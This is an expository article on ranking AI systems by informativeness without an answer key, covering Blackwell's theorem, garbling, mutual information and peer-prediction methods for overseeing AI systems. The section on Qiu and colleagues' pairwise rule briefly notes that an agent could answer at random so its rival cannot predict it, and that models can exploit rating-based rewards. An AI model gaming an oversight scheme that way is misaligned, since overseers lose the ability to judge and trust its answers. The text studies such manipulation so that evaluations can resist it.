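# Ranking AI Systems by Informativeness Without Ground Truth

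## Blackwell's order and the problem of grading without answers

Ranking AI systems by informativeness means ordering them by how much their answers reveal about the questions people ask them. This is simple when the correct answers, which researchers call the ground truth, are available, because we can count how many each system gets right. But nobody has the ground truth for many of the questions people most want help with.

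Suppose a drug company asks two AI systems whether a new compound will be safe for the liver over twenty years of use. One system answers yes and the other no. No chemist can tell which is right by reading the answers, and a trial to find out would take twenty years. Someone at the company, the overseer, has to decide now which system to believe.

The overseer cannot grade the answers but can still compare how well each system predicts the other's. If one system can predict the other's answers, including its mistakes, and the other does much worse in return, this may suggest that the better predictor knows more. For example, a chess master can often guess which bad move a beginner is about to play, while the beginner has little idea what the master will do.

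Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "knows more" means. Statistics offers one possible exact definition. Around 1950, David Blackwell, a mathematician then at Howard University, studied when one source of information is at least as useful as another to anyone, whatever decision they face.

### States, signals and garbling

The *state* is the unknown fact that a question is about. In the drug case, the two states are yes (the compound is safe) and no (it is not). An agent's *signal* is what it observes, which may depend on the state and on chance. An agent's *information structure* is the table of probabilities of each signal in each state. Blackwell called such a table an experiment, and information theorists call it a channel.

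Three agents answer a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely at the outset. Agent A is right 90% of the time, B 80% and C 70%, whichever answer is correct. Each agent's answer is the signal it observed.

| True state | A: yes | A: no | B: yes | B: no | C: yes | C: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| no | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

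A *garbling* is a signal that someone makes from another signal by adding noise or dropping detail, without looking at the state again. Picture a clerk who receives A's answer and passes on an answer of his own. The clerk knows nothing about the compound. He follows a fixed rule, with dice if the rule calls for them, and the rule is itself a table:

| A's answer | Clerk passes on yes | Clerk passes on no |
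|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| no | 0.125 | 0.875 |

The clerk flips A's answer with probability 0.125. The answer he passes on is right if A was right and he left the answer alone, which has probability 0.9 × 0.875 = 0.7875, or if A was wrong and he flipped the answer, which has probability 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.0125. These add up to exactly 0.8 in both states, so anyone who sees only the clerk's answers and the true states cannot tell the clerk from B.

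Flipping each of A's answers with probability 1/4 makes them as reliable as C's, and flipping each of B's with probability 1/6 does the same.

Garbling can also discard a distinction. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an online lecture with worked code, starts from a table with three signals, which one can read as "yes", "unsure" and "no". Their probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 when the state is yes, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 when it is no. Replacing every "unsure" with a coin toss between the other two gives a yes/no answer that is right 75% of the time. Someone who hears "yes" can no longer tell whether the original signal was "yes" or "unsure".

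### The theorem

How useful an information structure is depends on the decision problem. A decision problem consists of the available actions and a payoff for each action in each state. The decision-maker sees a signal, works out how likely each state now is, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. The structure's value for that problem is the expected payoff from acting this way, calculated before the signal arrives.

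Suppose approving the compound earns 1 if it is safe and loses 3 if it is not, and rejecting it earns 0. After a yes from A, the compound is safe with probability 0.9, so approval has an expected payoff of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. A answers yes half the time, so its answer is worth 0.3. The same calculation gives 0.1 for B. After a yes from C, approval has an expected payoff of 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the company would reject the compound whatever C answered, and C's answer is worth nothing. If the decision-maker instead earns 1 for a correct guess, the three values are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The agents rank in the same order in both problems, though the gaps between them differ.

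One information structure has *Blackwell dominance* over another when it is worth at least as much in every decision problem. There are infinitely many decision problems, so nobody could establish dominance by going through them one at a time. Blackwell's theorem removes the need. It is an equivalence between two conditions:

1. For every decision problem, A's signal is worth at least as much as B's.
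2. Some garbling of A's signal has exactly B's table.

Several people helped establish the equivalence. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, credited the comparison by usefulness to Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. He proved that condition 2 implies condition 1, but proved the converse only for two states and called the general case "not known". Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credited Sherman and Stein with the equivalence for experiments with finitely many outcomes, gave a new proof and removed that restriction.

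*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) explains in words why a signal is at least as useful as any garbling of it. Suppose that B's table is a garbling of A's, and take any decision problem together with the best rule for acting on B's signal. Someone who has only A's signal can garble it to produce a synthetic signal with B's probabilities in every state, then apply the rule to that. Their expected payoff in each state is the same as with B's signal. They may do better by using A's signal directly, but they never have to do worse.

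In matrix form, P is A's table, Q is B's, M is the garbling and D is the rule, with states as the rows of P and Q. If PM = Q, then P(MD) = (PM)D = QD. Applying the rule MD to A's signal therefore gives the same probabilities in each state as applying D to B's.

The converse assumes only that, for each decision problem, some way of using A's signal gives as good a payoff as using B's. To prove the converse, we must show that a single garbling table turns A's signal into B's. We have not yet shown that the ways of using A's signal in different problems all come from the same garbling.

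Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, closes the gap with a game. A critic assigns a loss between 0 and 1 to each of B's possible answers in each state, and a garbler chooses a garbling of A's signal. The critic's score is the expected loss from the garbled signal minus the expected loss from B's own signal, summed over the states. Since A is at least as useful as B, the garbler can keep the score at or below zero against any assignment the critic announces beforehand. A game of this form has an equilibrium, so a single garbling keeps the score at or below zero against every assignment.

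If this garbling produced some answer more often in some state than B does, the critic could score above zero by assigning a loss of 1 to that answer in that state and 0 to everything else. But the critic can't score above zero against this garbling, so no answer comes up more often than it does with B in any state. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so no answer comes up less often either, and the garbled signal has exactly B's table.

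Another proof, which the textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) adapts from de Oliveira, is geometric. The results a decision-maker can achieve with A's signal form a convex set. If B's signal makes a result outside that set possible, a flat surface separates that result from the set, and the surface's coefficients serve as payoffs for a decision in which B's signal is worth more. The example shows this with A and B swapped. No garbling of B's answers is right more than 80% of the time on average over the two states, while A's answers are right 90% of the time. The separating decision simply pays 1 for a correct guess.

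### Testing for dominance

Once both tables are on paper, a computer can check condition 2. Let p be the probability that the clerk passes on yes after A answers yes, and q the probability that he passes on yes after A answers no. Matching B's table requires

0.9p + 0.1q = 0.8 (when the state is yes)

0.1p + 0.9q = 0.2 (when the state is no)

with p and q both between 0 and 1. The solution is p = 0.875 and q = 0.125, the clerk's rule from before, so A dominates B. To ask whether B dominates A, exchange the tables:

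0.8p + 0.2q = 0.9

0.2p + 0.8q = 0.1

The only solution is p = 7/6 and q = −1/6, and these are not probabilities. B does not dominate A.

Larger cases work the same way. The unknowns are the entries of the garbling table, which must be non-negative, each row must sum to 1, and the garbled table must equal the target. These conditions are all linear, so the test is a linear program, which standard software can solve quickly. For its three-signal example, QuantEcon instead ran a general numerical search. The search found a garbling from three signals to two with an error of about five billionths, but in the reverse direction the smallest error it found was 0.144.

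When no exact garbling exists, statisticians use the deficiency to measure how far the best garbling falls short. *On Experiments* (van Rooyen, 2025) also computes this by linear programming. The garbling of B that best approximates A leaves B's answers unchanged, and the resulting probabilities still differ from A's by 0.1 in each state.

With two states and two signals, the comparison needs no program. Blackwell showed that comparing the beliefs the signals produce is enough. A's answers move the probability of yes from 0.5 to 0.9 or 0.1, B's to 0.8 or 0.2, and C's to 0.7 or 0.3. A's pair encloses B's, and B's encloses C's, so A dominates B and B dominates C.

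This picture also shows why garbling B cannot produce A. When the clerk passes on a yes, A's answer was yes with probability 0.875 and no with probability 0.125, so the resulting belief is the average 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.8. Adding noise to B's answers only averages the beliefs further, so it cannot restore A's more extreme beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1.

With more states, a very small difference can change the test's result. In an example from Blackwell, a two-valued signal comes up "1" with probability 0, 0.5 and 1 in three states. It dominates another two-valued signal only if that signal's middle probability is exactly the average of its outer two. A signal with probabilities 0, 0.5 and 1 passes, and one with 0, 0.51 and 1 fails. Estimating the tables from data will introduce errors larger than that, so a measure of the shortfall is more useful in practice than a yes-or-no result.

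A worse difficulty is that an overseer without ground truth cannot estimate A's table, which the program takes as input. The table's entries are A's reliabilities in each state, and estimating them requires knowing the state on a fair number of questions.

### Measuring information in bits

Dominance can establish that one system is more informative than another, but not by how much. In many pairs neither system dominates, and the two are then *incomparable*. Information theory offers numerical measures that are defined for every pair.

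*Entropy* measures uncertainty. It is the average of −log₂ p over all possibilities, weighted by probability, where p is the probability of each possibility. Its unit is the bit. Before anyone answers, the yes/no question has an entropy of 1 bit. *Conditional entropy* is the average uncertainty that remains after one learns something. After A's answer, the two possibilities have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, so the conditional entropy is 0.469 bits. *Mutual information* is the reduction in uncertainty, which here is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. It is symmetric, so learning the state also reduces uncertainty about A's answer by 0.531 bits.

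| Agent | Right | Uncertainty left (bits) | Mutual information with the state (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| B | 80% | 0.722 | 0.278 |
| C | 70% | 0.881 | 0.119 |

B is right nearly as often as A but carries only about half as much information. A source that is right 50% of the time on this question carries none, so the comparison has to measure how far each source's accuracy is above 50%.

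*Log loss* applies the same idea to forecasts. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. When a forecaster hears A answer yes, and therefore gives yes a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 0.152 bits if the state is yes and 3.32 bits if it is no. The state is yes in nine out of ten such cases, so the average penalty is 0.469 bits.

This equals the conditional entropy because van Rooyen defines the entropy for any penalty as the smallest expected penalty a decision-maker can achieve, and log loss yields Shannon's entropy, the one just described. Log loss is also *proper*, meaning that a forecaster minimises the expected penalty by reporting the probabilities it holds. A forecaster that claimed 99% certainty based on A's answers would incur an average penalty of 0.677 bits instead of 0.469. In a scheme that compares agents by how well they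 predict, a badly chosen penalty would reward agents for reporting probabilities they don't hold.

Garbling cannot increase mutual information with the state, a result known as the data processing inequality. So if A dominates B, A has at least as much mutual information with the state as B does. But as Rauh and colleagues stress, A can have more mutual information than B without dominating it, because a decision may depend on one part of the information and mutual information measures only the total.

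The statistician Morris DeGroot allowed any concave function of the probabilities to count as a measure of uncertainty, and entropy is one such function. As QuantEcon explains, A dominates B precisely when A leaves no more expected uncertainty than B on every measure in this family. A must therefore do at least as well as B on entropy to dominate it, but that alone is not enough.

### Flint's proposal

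Blackwell was comparing sampling procedures. Alex Flint, an independent researcher, suggested in a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, that Blackwell's order might describe what an AI system knows. Paxton (2026) dates the post to 2023 in a survey, *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*. The post may well be older, since Flint (2021) posed the underlying question in a series from May 2021, *The accumulation of knowledge*. In that series, Flint asks what it means, at the level of physics, for knowledge to accumulate in some region of a closed system, and argues in one instalment that knowledge is not just mutual information.

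Flint wanted a definition of knowledge that would let people find out what an agent knows without trusting what it tells them. His example is a robot vacuum cleaner. Its owners might want to switch it off if they discovered that it had developed a sophisticated understanding of human psychology. They would worry less if it had merely stored recordings of the household, even though a great deal of psychology could in principle be derived from them. Mutual information does not distinguish the two cases, because deriving a theory from recordings does not increase it. Flint suspected that knowledge involves keeping and discarding information so that what remains is useful for as wide a range of goals as possible. Blackwell's order, which he met through the paper by Rauh and colleagues, gives "useful for every goal" a precise meaning.

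Blackwell's order fits the problem less well than it seems to, and Flint himself thought it helped only a little. A theory that the robot computes from its recordings is a garbling of those recordings, so Blackwell's order ranks the robot with the full hard drive at least as high as the robot with the theory. A reader of the post raised the related objection that for any piece of information, one can construct a goal that makes it valuable, so a standard that counts every goal cannot mark any information as irrelevant.

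Paxton is more enthusiastic and claims too much, writing that an AI whose picture of the world is a garbling of reality will make suboptimal decisions for any objective. The theorem shows that a garbled source is never better than the original, but it can be just as good. For example, if the loss from approving an unsafe compound rises from 3 to 10, the company should reject the compound whatever A, B or C answers. All three are then worth nothing, so A has no advantage. Paxton also lists as an open problem how to test whether one language model's internal representations dominate another's.

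### From prediction to knowledge

What Flint's proposal offers the overseer is a meaning for "A knows more than B" that does not depend on anyone's particular goals. It does not supply the tables. The appeal of *mutual prediction*, in which each agent predicts the other's answer and the overseer compares the two success rates, is that it needs no tables and no answer key, only the answers and the predictions. Written out as a chain, the inference runs:

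1. A predicts B's answers better than B predicts A's.
2. So A could reproduce B's answers.
3. So B's information is a garbling of A's.
4. So A knows more about the question.

The move from 1 to 2 goes from a difference in success rates to the claim that A can generate what B would have answered. It assumes that the comparison is fair to both agents and that A's success rate is both higher than B's and high enough to count as reproduction.

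Predicting B (2) depends on how the two agents' answers relate to each other, while dominance (3) depends on how each agent's answers relate to the state. So 2 supports 3 only if whatever lets A predict B is also information about the question.

The last link, from 3 to 4, depends on Blackwell's theorem and Flint's suggestion that knowing more means having information at least as useful for every decision. It also depends on the assumption that an agent can use the information it has, because the decision-makers in the theorem calculate every probability without effort or error.

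## The case that whoever predicts the other better knows more

The usual argument for this inference is that an agent with more information can simulate one with less, working out what it would answer by ignoring whatever it hasn't seen. The agent with less information can't do the reverse, because it lacks what the other knows. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) proposes a method based on this idea for judging language models without an answer key.

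### An example where it holds exactly

Suppose a question has eight equally likely states, numbered 1 to 8. Agent A learns which state holds. Agent B learns only whether it is in the lower half (1 to 4) or the upper half (5 to 8). Each agent reports what it has learned.

If A observes state 6, it can predict that B will report the upper half. The same reasoning applies in every other state, so A always predicts B correctly. If B observes the upper half, A could report 5, 6, 7 or 8, so B's guess is right one time in four. B therefore has 2 bits of uncertainty about A's answer, while A has none about B's.

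In this example, the inference from better prediction to greater knowledge holds. A predicts B far better than B predicts A, and A's predictions are perfect, so A can reproduce B's answers. The rule A uses, "report the half that contains the state", depends only on A's signal, so it is a garbling that drops detail without adding noise. By Blackwell's theorem, A's information is at least as useful as B's for every decision. It is more useful for some decisions, since someone who must name the exact state will always succeed with A's answer but only a quarter of the time with B's.

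Part of this reasoning applies beyond the example. Whenever one agent can predict another's answer with certainty from its own signal, the prediction rule is a garbling that turns the predictor's signal into the other's answer, so the predictor is at least as informative. Near-perfect prediction does not guarantee this. An agent that is right 99% of the time predicts an infallible agent's answer correctly 99% of the time but still knows less.

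In this case, B's poor predictions of A show that A knows strictly more, because everything A sees beyond what B sees is information about the state.

### When experts know what novices believe

In the eight-state example, B's information is part of A's. How much mutual prediction can reveal about real agents depends on how often their knowledge is nested this way. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) started by assuming nesting in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*.

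They wanted to pay crowd workers for good answers that nobody could check. Researchers had already designed many such payment schemes, known as peer prediction, which score an answer by its relation to other people's answers. Most of these schemes, roughly speaking, pay people for agreeing with each other, which can disadvantage experts. For example, most people will say Florida when asked which US state is closest to Africa, but the answer is Maine. An expert who knows this still has a reason to write Florida if they expect to be paid for agreement.

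Kong and Schoenebeck assume that agents with more expertise, or who put in more effort, know the beliefs of agents with less. For example, someone who has looked up the answer and found Maine also knows that most people will say Florida, while those who say Florida have no particular reason to think of Maine.

They make this precise with a *hierarchical information structure*. Workers can examine a task by several methods, each of which produces a signal. One method ranks above another if nobody can carry it out without also carrying out the other, so a worker who uses the higher method also receives the lower method's signal with no extra effort. Some pairs of methods may be unranked.

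The main example is grading essays. Each essay is good or bad in quality, well or badly written, and long or short. Quality and writing match in 80% of essays, and length is unrelated to either. An evaluator can judge length with 100% accuracy, writing with 90%, and quality with 70%. Anyone who reads closely enough to judge the quality also forms a view of the writing and the length.

Suppose one evaluator reads closely and judges the quality, while the other judges only the writing. With these numbers, two verdicts on the writing agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the closer reader can correctly guess the other's verdict on the writing 82% of the time. The other evaluator can correctly guess the closer reader's verdict on quality only 59.6% of the time. The better-informed evaluator is the better predictor, as the assumption implies.

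But the gap reflects the difficulty of the target as well as expertise. The evaluator who judged only the writing has to predict verdicts on quality, which are so noisy that even a second close reader would guess them correctly only 59.6% of the time.

Kong and Schoenebeck prove that if all agents start from the same probabilities and the scoring rule is proper, an agent who sees more will, on average, predict any given target at least as well as one who sees less. But this result compares agents predicting the same target. In mutual prediction, A predicts B and B predicts A, so the targets differ and one may be easier to predict than the other.

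The example also shows why ordinary measures of shared information can miss expertise. An evaluator who judges only length and writing has almost 99% as much mutual information with a close reader's three signals as another close reader has. A payment based on that total would hardly reward judging quality. Kong and Schoenebeck therefore pay for each level separately. For quality, they count only what an evaluator's signals reveal about another evaluator's quality verdict once the length and writing verdicts are known. By this measure, the close reader has 2.8 times as much information as the evaluator who stopped at the writing.

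One version of their scheme works out the hierarchy from the workers' reports, treating a worker as more expert if they can write out other people's answers. Each worker answers a long batch of tasks and can also fill in extra answer sheets with the answers that someone using an easier method would have given. The scheme groups similar sheets together, then ranks group A above group B if a worker whose own answers belong to A also filled in a sheet that belongs to B. With enough tasks, and payments that make honest effort worthwhile, the scheme recovers the true hierarchy.

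It can do so only because the assumption already specifies what the extra sheets mean. Kong and Schoenebeck acknowledge that the assumption can fail. If the less expert workers secretly agree to base their answers on something irrelevant, such as the third letter of the third word, the experts won't be able to predict those answers.

### Ordering answers by who predicts whom

The 2018 paper was purely theoretical. *Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior* (Kong, Li and colleagues, 2021) weakened the assumption and tested the idea on people. Respondents gave their own answer and predicted what other people would answer. Each response is an answer-prediction pair, such as "4, and others will say 3".

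In their model, each respondent belongs to a type, and each type has its own, possibly random, way of producing an answer, which the paper calls an oracle. Respondents answer by running their own type's oracle. To predict what others will say, they run either that oracle or the oracle of another type whose thinking they can reproduce.

Three tables describe this:

- W has a row for each type and gives the probability of each answer from that type's oracle.
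- Λ gives, for each pair of types, the probability that a respondent belongs to the first type and makes a prediction by running the second type's oracle.
- M gives the probability of each answer-prediction pair.

They are related by M = WᵀΛW. The probability that someone answers 4 and predicts 3 is a sum over all pairs of types. Each pair's term is the product of the probability that the first type answers 4, the pair's entry in Λ, and the probability that the second type's oracle produces 3.

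The paper's own example has two types. Type 0 makes up 70% of respondents and answers 3 with probability 0.8 and 6 with probability 0.2. Type 1 makes up the other 30% and always answers 4. When predicting, type 0 can only run its own oracle, while type 1 runs its own half the time and type 0's half the time. With type 1 listed first, this gives

Λ = [0.15, 0.15; 0, 0.7]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. Multiplying out gives M:

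| Answer given | Predicts 4 | Predicts 3 | Predicts 6 | Share giving this answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.150 | 0.120 | 0.030 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.448 | 0.112 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.112 | 0.028 | 0.14 |

Plurality voting, which picks the most common answer, would choose 3. The predictions favor 4, because some people who answered 4 predicted 3 or 6, but nobody who answered 3 or 6 predicted 4.

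The key assumption is that Λ is *upper-triangular*, meaning that the types can be ordered so that no type ever runs the oracle of a type above it. The example satisfies this because of the zero in the second row of Λ. The assumption is weaker than the 2018 one, because a type does not have to be able to reproduce the thinking of every type below it.

Counting answer-prediction pairs gives an estimate of M, even though the types are unobserved. For each possible order of the answers, the ranking algorithm arranges the rows and columns of M in that order and sums the squares of the entries above the diagonal. It chooses the order with the largest sum. Those entries come from people who gave a higher-ranked answer and predicted a lower-ranked one, so the algorithm looks for the order in which people predict answers ranked below their own as much as possible.

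In the example, the order 4, 3, 6 scores 0.0278 and the order 3, 4, 6 scores 0.0134. The order 4, 6, 3 ties for first place because 3 and 6 come from the same oracle. The algorithm breaks the tie by putting the more popular answer higher, so the final ranking is 4, 3, 6.

Kong and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds a correct order of the types when the data fit the model perfectly and each type always gives a single answer of its own. In the model, a more sophisticated type is one that can reproduce the thinking of others who cannot reproduce its own, so the proof doesn't show that the top type answers the question correctly. Testing whether more sophisticated people tend to be right requires questions with known answers.

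### Tests on people

Kong and colleagues ran four studies with 152 questions in total, and used the correct answers only to score the results. Most respondents in mathematics and Go came from leading Chinese universities. For the Go questions, respondents had to find the move that would save or kill a group of stones.

| Subject | Questions | Top-ranked answer correct | Most common answer correct |
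|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 35 | 29 | 24 |
| Go | 30 | 28 | 23 |
| General knowledge | 44 | 41 | 35 |
| Chinese pronunciation | 43 | 36 | 34 |
| Total | 152 | 134 | 116 |

The method was wrong on 18 questions and plurality voting on 36, so it halved the number of errors.

One mathematics question was how many times a circle turns when it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. Of 217 people, 134 said 3, the ratio of the two circumferences. The correct answer is 4, which 16 people gave. The centre of the small circle travels around a circle with four times the small circle's radius, so it covers four of the small circle's circumferences. The algorithm ranked 4 first, although 3, 6 and 9 were all more popular.

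The correct answer had even less support on a question about which river forms the border between China and North Korea. Of 82 respondents, 74 named the Yalu and only three gave the full answer, the Yalu and the Tumen, but the algorithm ranked the full answer first. The researchers discarded any answer given by 3% of respondents or fewer before ranking the rest, so they would have excluded the correct answer if only two people had given it.

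The results are less clear for a puzzle about taxis. In a city where 85% of taxis are green and 15% are blue, a witness who is right 80% of the time reports seeing a blue taxi. What is the probability that the taxi was blue? The witness would correctly report blue for 12% of all taxis (0.15 × 0.8) and mistakenly report blue for 17% (0.85 × 0.2), so the answer is 12/29, or about 41%. Many people answer 80% because they forget how rare blue taxis are.

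The algorithm produced the order 41%, 50%, 80%, 12%, 15%, 20%. People who answered 41%, the most sophisticated group, predicted the common mistake of 80%. But they failed to predict the strangest mistakes, 12% and 20%, which people who answered 80% did predict. This contradicts the 2018 assumption that experts know what all less expert people believe, though the newer model allows it. It also means that comparing two individuals this way can fail. If one person says 41% and another says 20%, neither may be able to predict the other's answer, even though 41% is right and 20% is far off.

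Some of the questions were well-known puzzles, such as the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant must decide whether to switch doors. People who have learned the solution to a famous puzzle have usually learned the famous mistake too, which suits the method well. The Go problems had no famous mistakes, but the method still got 28 right against 23.

The hierarchy model also tended to fit the responses better when the algorithm's top answer was correct. Anyone can measure this fit without knowing the correct answer, so a poor fit gives some warning that the top answer is wrong.

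Kong and colleagues also asked a class why bar chairs are high. The most common answer was that the bar counter is high. The method's top-ranked answer was that a high chair allows better eye contact with people who are standing. This question has no answer key, which makes it closer to the overseer's situation but also means we can't say whether the method chose well.

All of these results rank answers within a crowd, which falls short of ranking two agents. The respondents predicted what "other people" would say, not what a particular person would. The algorithm also needs enough people giving each answer to show a pattern, and it ranks someone who guessed 4 on the circle question the same as someone who derived it. The order of any two people might also reverse on the next question. An overseer with one answer from each of two AI systems doesn't have the crowd the algorithm needs.

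### Answers more popular than people expect

In an older method, respondents also predict other people's answers, but as percentages. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that is more popular than respondents predicted.

When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people say yes because it is a large and famous city. Those who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg. People who say yes expect almost everyone to agree with them, and people who say no also expect most others to say yes. The average prediction therefore overestimates the yes vote, and the correct answer, "no", is more popular than predicted.

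One might hope to get the same benefit by asking people how confident they are. Prelec and colleagues show that this can't work in general, even with ideal respondents. They construct two questions on which the votes and the confidence levels are identical but the correct answers differ. The last row of the table follows from their numbers:

| | Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? (no) | Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? (yes) |
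|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Yes vote predicted by yes voters | 86% | 50% |
| Yes vote predicted by no voters | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |

Someone who saw only the first three rows could not tell the questions apart. The predictions separate them, because the yes vote is below the average prediction on Philadelphia and above it on Columbia.

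In both columns, the people who are right also make the better predictions. The actual yes vote is 67%. On Philadelphia the no voters come closer, predicting 71%, and on Columbia the yes voters do, predicting 50%. This pattern follows from the model, in which everyone knows what the vote would be if yes were correct and what it would be if no were correct. Each person predicts a blend of the two, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. The more probability a person gives to the truth, the closer their prediction comes to the actual vote. Better prediction therefore indicates better knowledge here, and the comparison is fair because everyone predicts the same thing.

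For questions with more than two answers, Prelec and colleagues derive a formula that comes close to mutual prediction. It scores an answer A by multiplying A's share of the vote by a sum of ratios, one for each possible answer B, including A itself. Each ratio is the chance A's supporters give that another person says B, divided by the chance B's supporters give that another person says A. In the Philadelphia example, "no" scores 1/3 × (1 + 5) = 2 and "yes" scores 2/3 × (1 + 1/5) = 0.8. The 5 is 5/7 divided by 1/7, because "no" voters expect a 5/7 chance that another person says yes, while "yes" voters expect only a 1/7 chance that another person says no. Under the model's assumptions, the answer with the highest score is correct.

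However, the formula identifies who is better informed on one question, and it does not rank the agents' information structures. The people who know about Harrisburg received a better signal this time, but all respondents in the model draw their signals from the same table of probabilities, so they would rank equally in Blackwell's order.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items covering state capitals, general knowledge, artwork prices and skin lesions, the last judged by dermatologists. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* reports weaker results for forecasts of real events. The rule did worse than both a simple vote and a confidence-weighted vote among 32 participants who called themselves extremely knowledgeable,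 but slightly better than either among those who scored highest on a knowledge test.

Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, come closer to ranking agents. In their model, experts draw signals from a more informative source than novices do. Each person gives a probability that a statement is true and predicts the average probability that others will give. The method then averages everyone's probabilities, giving a person more weight the further their own probability is from the average they predicted. Someone who says 90% and expects others to average 60% counts for three times as much as someone who says 70% and expects the same average.

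The argument uses Blackwell's theorem. If everyone starts from the same probabilities, this distance is proportional to how far a person's signal has moved them from those probabilities. On average, more informative signals move people further, so experts receive more weight. In a large crowd of agents like A, B and C from the running example, A's answer would move its belief by 0.4, B's by 0.3 and C's by 0.2, so their weights would be in the ratio 4:3:2.

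Martinie and colleagues tested the method on 500 true-or-false science statements with 459 participants. It scored about 6 points higher than a simple average of the forecasts, on a scale where 100 is perfect, after they adjusted both to be less cautious. The advantage rose to about 9 points on the hardest statements and was not significant on the easiest, where most people knew the answer. The method did no better than averaging on a set of basketball forecasts that seemed to include none from experts.

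The weights do not depend on whether a person predicts others accurately. Someone with an eccentric opinion who knows that nobody shares it will also receive a large weight. The theory rules this out by assuming that everyone starts with the same beliefs and changes them only in response to evidence. *Whose data can we trust*, a study of survey respondents, instead scores accuracy by how far people's predictions of others' answers are from the actual answers. This is closer to mutual prediction, although people are still predicting a whole population rather than a single rival.

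### A pairwise rule for AI systems

Qiu and colleagues compared two agents directly in the slides for their presentation at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. They began by asking each audience member to answer the circle question and to predict what a randomly chosen person in the room would most likely say. The speaker, playing someone hopeless at mathematics, had to work out the right answer from these pairs of numbers.

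Their rule takes four inputs: Alice's answer, Bob's answer, Alice's prediction of Bob's answer and Bob's prediction of Alice's. It ranks Alice as the stronger expert if her prediction is right and Bob's is wrong. For example, suppose Alice answers 4 and predicts that Bob will say 3, while Bob answers 3 and predicts that Alice will also say 3. Only Alice's prediction is right, so the rule ranks her higher.

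If both predictions are right or both are wrong, the rule favours neither agent. In the eight-state example, it would favour A on three questions out of four and never favour B. In the taxi puzzle, it would probably not distinguish a person who said 41% from one who said 20%. For larger groups, Qiu and colleagues suggest applying it to every pair. They credit the idea to existing research on peer prediction.

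Since the rule needs no answer key, Alice and Bob could be AI systems far more capable than any human. Developers might also use the result as a training reward instead of human ratings, which a model can learn to exploit.

According to Qiu and colleagues, one can prove that the rule works for any agents, but only under "rather strong assumptions". They list three:

- **Honesty.** Each agent reports its real answer and its real prediction. An agent that wanted to look expert could answer at random, so that its rival could never predict it. Much of the rest of the talk is about how to prevent this sort of manipulation.
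- **A shared prior.** The agents start from the same probabilities and differ only in what they have observed. Otherwise an agent with more information might predict badly because it misjudges how the other one thinks. In the paper, Qiu and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, since developers may train different models on different data.
- **Ideal Bayesian reasoning.** Each agent draws every conclusion that its information supports. An agent that has the relevant facts but cannot work out what they imply for the other's answer would lose a comparison that it ought to win.

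Under these assumptions, a failed prediction cannot result from lying, different starting beliefs or poor reasoning. It can only result from a lack of information about the other agent's answer, which the rule is meant to detect. But the three assumptions don't imply that one agent's information contains the other's. The eight-state example relied on this condition, and Kong and Schoenebeck had to assume it separately.

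Qiu and colleagues think the rule will probably have to work without honesty, a shared prior or ideal reasoning before anyone can realistically use it to oversee AI systems. The method they later tested on language models measures how much each agent's answer helps a third party predict the others, so the agents don't have to predict each other.

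## The case for scoring answers by how much they help predict other answers

Since one agent may be harder to predict than the other, an overseer who uses mutual prediction could score each agent by how much its answer improves predictions of the other's. This removes the unfairness, but it also makes every pair of agents tie, because mutual information is the same in both directions. In the eight-state example, A's report removes the only bit of uncertainty about B's report, and B's report removes one of the 3 bits of uncertainty about A's. Both agents score 1 bit, although A knows much more.

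The overseer can break the tie by using a third agent, C. It measures how much A's and B's answers each reveal about C's answer, then compares the two amounts. This gives A and B the same target, and neither has to predict anything.

### Why a garbled answer reveals less

The data processing inequality also holds with C's answer in place of the state. Garbling a signal cannot increase its mutual information with C's answer, as long as whoever garbles it doesn't look at that answer.

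Take the clerk who flips A's answer with probability 0.125. Someone who already has A's answer learns nothing more about C's from the clerk's, so the two answers together carry exactly as much information about C's as A's does alone. That total also equals the information in the clerk's answer plus whatever A's adds to it. With I for mutual information and K for the clerk's answer,

I(A; C) = I(K; C) + I(A; C | K) ≥ I(K; C)

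The term I(A; C | K) is the information A's answer adds about C's answer for someone who already knows the clerk's. It cannot be negative, so A's answer gives at least as much information about C's as the clerk's does.

Unlike the clerk, B never sees A's answer, but the inequality still applies if C's errors are unrelated to A's and to B's once the state is fixed, which statisticians call conditional independence. How often B agrees with C then depends only on their two tables. The clerk has the same table as B, so both agree with C with the same probability, which is 0.66 × 0.875 + 0.34 × 0.125 = 0.62 for the clerk and 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62 for B.

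| Pair | Agree | Shared information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 74% | 0.173 |
| A and C | 66% | 0.075 |
| B and C | 62% | 0.042 |

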